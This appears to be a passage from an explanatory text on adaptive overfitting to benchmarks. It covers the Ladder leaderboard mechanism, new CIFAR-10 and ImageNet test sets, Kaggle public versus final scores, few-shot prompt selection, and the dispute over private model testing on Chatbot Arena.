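Blum and Hardt designed their method, the Ladder, for contests in which participants submit predictions for a test set with hidden labels. It reports a new score only when a team clearly beats its own previous best. In terms of accuracy, with a step of 1 point, the organiser does the following for each submission:

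1. Compute the accuracy on the hidden labels.
2. If it exceeds the team's displayed score by more than 1 point, round it to the nearest point and display it.
3. Otherwise, leave the old score on display.

If a team's submissions score 84.3, 84.6, 85.2 and 83.1 percent, the leaderboard shows 84, 84, 85 and 85. The team can't tell whether its second submission was slightly better or much worse than its first. This defeats the random-label attack, which relies on identifying the submissions, among many similar ones, that are slightly better than average.

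A displayed score can rise only a limited number of times, so a long contest has far fewer possible sequences of feedback. Blum and Hardt apply the union bound to these sequences to show that the error is at most on the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $(\ln k/n)^{1/2}$, even for a fixed list of submissions.

The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. Earlier work had shown, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptive questions. The Ladder avoids this limit because it leaves most of them unanswered.

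A step size is hard to choose before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version compares the new and old predictions example by example, and displays the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. For example, if one spam filter is right and the other wrong on 5 percent of 4,000 test emails, the new filter needs a lead of about 0.35 percentage points.

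They tested this version against the random-label attack, using 4,000 labels to compute the leaderboard scores and 8,000 others to check them independently. Scores on the usual leaderboard, which displays every score to five decimal places, soon became badly wrong. The Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of the random submissions.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. This contest had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm in such cases. The evidence that it corrects a leaderboard distorted by overfitting comes from the artificial attack.

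Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. Research groups that read one another's papers resemble a participant with many accounts, so giving each group its own Ladder would offer less protection than the basic theorem suggests. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter alternative that keeps one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, regardless of who submits.

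Neither defence can protect a benchmark whose test labels are public, because anyone can compute an exact score themselves as often as they like.

### New test sets for old image benchmarks

Image classification seemed likely to have this problem. By 2019, researchers had spent about ten years improving their scores on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photos, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger ones. Many researchers tuned directly on the data used for the reported score.

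In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the original, and 10,000 new ImageNet images from the photo website Flickr, with a range of upload dates similar to the original's. They modelled the new ImageNet set on the validation set because most papers had developed and tested their models on it. They then ran published models from the previous decade on the old and new images.

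| Model | Benchmark | Original images (%) | New images (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| Cudaconvnet, an early convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
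| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by much more than the sampling error of about 1 point. A fall of 11 points could look like proof of massive overfitting to the old test sets. To separate the possible causes, Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into three parts:

- **Adaptivity:** the old score is too high because researchers chose models using the old test images.
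- **Distribution:** the new images are harder for the models than the old ones.
- **Sampling:** the new score contains chance error because the new test set is finite.

Recht and colleagues found that accuracy improved more from model to model on new test images than on the old ones. Across all models, each extra percentage point on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The order of the models also hardly changed. Adaptivity should have made the gains smaller on the new images, because it should hurt later models more, whose designers had seen more results on the old images.

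Recht and colleagues attribute most of the fall to harder images. For ImageNet, they asked at least ten paid workers whether each candidate image belonged to its class and recorded the share who selected it. They then built three test sets from the same pool, differing only in how they used these shares. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched the original images' shares, 3.2 points lower on a set with a minimum share of 70 percent, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers selected most often. All three sets contained correctly labelled images, so a detail of the selection process changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

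Harder images can also make the slope exceed 1, so the slope is weaker evidence. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If every new image is harder by the same amount, accuracies converted with $\Phi^{-1}$ fall equally for all classifiers, so the gain from one classifier to another should be the same on both test sets. On this scale, the gain from cudaconvnet to the best CIFAR-10 model in the table is 0.94 on both test sets. The gain from AlexNet to PNASNet is 0.79 on the old ImageNet images and 0.74 on the new ones.

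This calculation is consistent with a little adaptive overfitting on ImageNet, although a wider spread of difficulty among the new images would have the same effect. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that adaptivity could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. To rule this out, researchers would need a second test set drawn from the original images at the start and kept hidden for years.

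### Public and final scores in Kaggle contests

Kaggle contests come close to this ideal. The organisers divide the test data into two parts. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows participants their scores on one part, which they can use to improve later submissions. The other part determines the final ranking. If the organisers divide the data at random, the two parts are equally difficult on average, so a systematic gap between the scores points to adaptive overfitting.

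*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and final rankings in 120 contests and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting" across many kinds of data, models and scoring rules. This extends the result from two image benchmarks to a much wider range of tasks, and largely avoids the problem that newly collected test images may be harder than the originals.

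One exception was a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which had nearly 2,000 participants. The team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, found that public and final scores generally move together during a contest but differ widely in some.

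Contests also differ from research benchmarks in ways that probably reduce overfitting. Participants know that prizes depend on the hidden part, so they have a reason to distrust small gains on the public part, unlike researchers whose papers will report the public score. Contests also end after a few months, while researchers may use a benchmark for ten years. Roelofs et al. therefore show that repeated use of a test set is often harmless, but not that a benchmark stays reliable indefinitely.

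### Why the damage was small

One likely reason is that the models are similar. Recht and colleagues noticed that the convolutional networks made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. As with similar configurations, errors that models share can't help one beat another, so it matters little how many models researchers could have built if the ones they test behave much alike.

Large test sets also help. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and the ImageNet validation set has 50,000. For a fixed list of a million models, the bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 3.0 points with 10,000 images and 1.3 with 50,000. The bound doesn't apply to adaptive choices, but it shows how a large test set limits the effect of luck.

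Test labels are harder to learn from scores when a benchmark has many classes. Knowing that a prediction is wrong reveals the right answer if there are two classes, but leaves 999 possibilities if there are 1,000. The random-label attack therefore gains much less from each submission on ImageNet than on a spam benchmark of the same size.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may also protect test sets without meaning to. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. But a team that looks at all its test scores and uses small differences among failed attempts to plan the next one isn't following that rule, even if it publishes only the success.

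Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour one explanation over another. The explanations are also less reassuring when a benchmark is small, has only two classes and is used to compare very different methods.

### Prompts, formats and agents

A language model's benchmark score depends on many choices. The evaluator chooses a prompt and an answer format, such as a single letter or a full sentence. The developer chooses a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. If the model works as an agent, its software also determines which tools it can use and how often it can retry. Each of these choices is a hyper-parameter if someone tries several options and keeps the one that scores best.

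Ten prompts, three answer formats, five checkpoints and four versions of the agent software make 600 configurations. On a benchmark with 500 tasks and an accuracy near 50 percent, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. If all 600 configurations were equally good, the best score would overstate its true accuracy by about 6.9 points if the errors were independent, or 2.2 points if they had a correlation of 0.9. Choosing among these configurations requires no training, so developers may not think of it as tuning.

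Researchers had claimed that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but they often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. In an early study, *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested what happens without those extra examples and showed how much a good prompt can depend on them.

Perez and colleagues tested nine models, including several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, on completing facts such as a person's birthplace. The tasks covered 41 kinds of facts, each with about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. They chose a prompt by leave-one-out cross-validation on the five examples, putting four in the prompt and measuring the log loss on the fifth. Because the order of the examples also affects a model's answers, they averaged over all 120 possible orders.

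Prompts chosen this way were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the prompt that did best on held-out examples. Cross-validation and a related method closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a random choice. For most model sizes, the prompt cross-validation chose beat the average prompt only about 56 percent of the time.

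The held-out examples were in addition to the five, so this compares tuning on very few examples with tuning on many more. It isn't evidence that a held-out split is better than cross-validation. Perez and colleagues also seem to have used the same held-out examples to find the best prompt and to measure its accuracy. If so, part of the gap comes from selection optimism.

The models in this study are now very old, so its figures don't describe current systems, but the accounting problem it identified still applies. If a developer tunes a prompt on 500 labelled examples and then puts five more in the prompt, the method has used 505, and a fair comparison would give other methods the same number.

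*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* studies self-improving systems that automate this kind of tuning. If each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next, the search is also adaptive, as it is in the yearly contest between spam filters.

Tuning against a benchmark can inflate scores even if no test item was in the training data. This is a separate problem from contamination, in which test items appear in a model's training data and the model can score well by recalling the answers.

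### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by human votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site then estimates a strength $\beta$ for each model such that

$$\Pr(\text{model } i \text{ beats model } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}},$$

and converts the strengths to a scale like TabArena's Elo ratings. New prompts arrive every day, so nobody can memorise a fixed test set. A developer can still submit many versions of a model and release the one with the highest score.

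In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happened. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 comparisons from the site and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They identified ten private versions from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterwards. According to the paper's conference version, one company tested 27 private versions before releasing a model that took second place.

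Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulating a family of versions with an average score of 1,200 points. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in their main text, but about 100 points from testing ten in a summary in the same paper. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because testing fewer versions can't give a larger expected gain. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57 percent of the votes between them, and one that leads by 100 points wins about 64 percent.

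They also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models between them. Their margins of error were about 20 points each, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but it shows that noise alone can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

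The site's operators disputed the estimate. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they simulated identical submissions, starting from real data, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with their objections, argues that the simulation by Singh and colleagues mixes real differences between versions with random error in their scores, and that its result depends entirely on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores vary.

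A rough calculation gives a result close to the operators' figure of 11 points for pure luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high.

The same calculation explains most of the disagreement. A 50-point gain from choosing the best of 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among their scores. If each version received 3,000 votes, random error would account for only about 5 percent of that variance, so about 3 of the 50 points would be selection optimism. The rest would be a real advantage, because the chosen version would keep winning more votes after release.

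That advantage may be unfair, because a developer who tests 27 versions has a larger tuning budget than one who tests a single version, and can rank higher even if its models are worse on average. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but the winning version is the one that Arena users prefer, which may not be the best for other purposes.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies, while the operators say their policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part. Both sides have an interest in the matter. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, and the operators depend on the site's reputation.

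Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the operators' first replies had missed the main point. If companies can withdraw their weaker versions without publishing the scores, they have an incentive to game the site. Readers also learn less about how good a company's typical model is.

Companies can also adapt to the site by training on its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts and votes. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a related test. The site's operators object that the gain may not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and is judged by a language model.

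LMArena's policy, published in May 2025, allows all developers to test several versions of a model before release. If a developer tests more than ten in parallel, the released model's score is provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. These votes are unbiased because they played no part in choosing which version to release. But if the score still includes 3,000 earlier votes that overstate it by 11 points on average, it would still be about 7 points too high when the provisional label is removed. Using only the new votes would remove this bias immediately.

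New votes can't correct for unequal numbers of attempts. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the results of every private version and limiting how many a company can test at once, to three for example. Publishing every result would also let readers estimate how much of a winner's lead came from selection.
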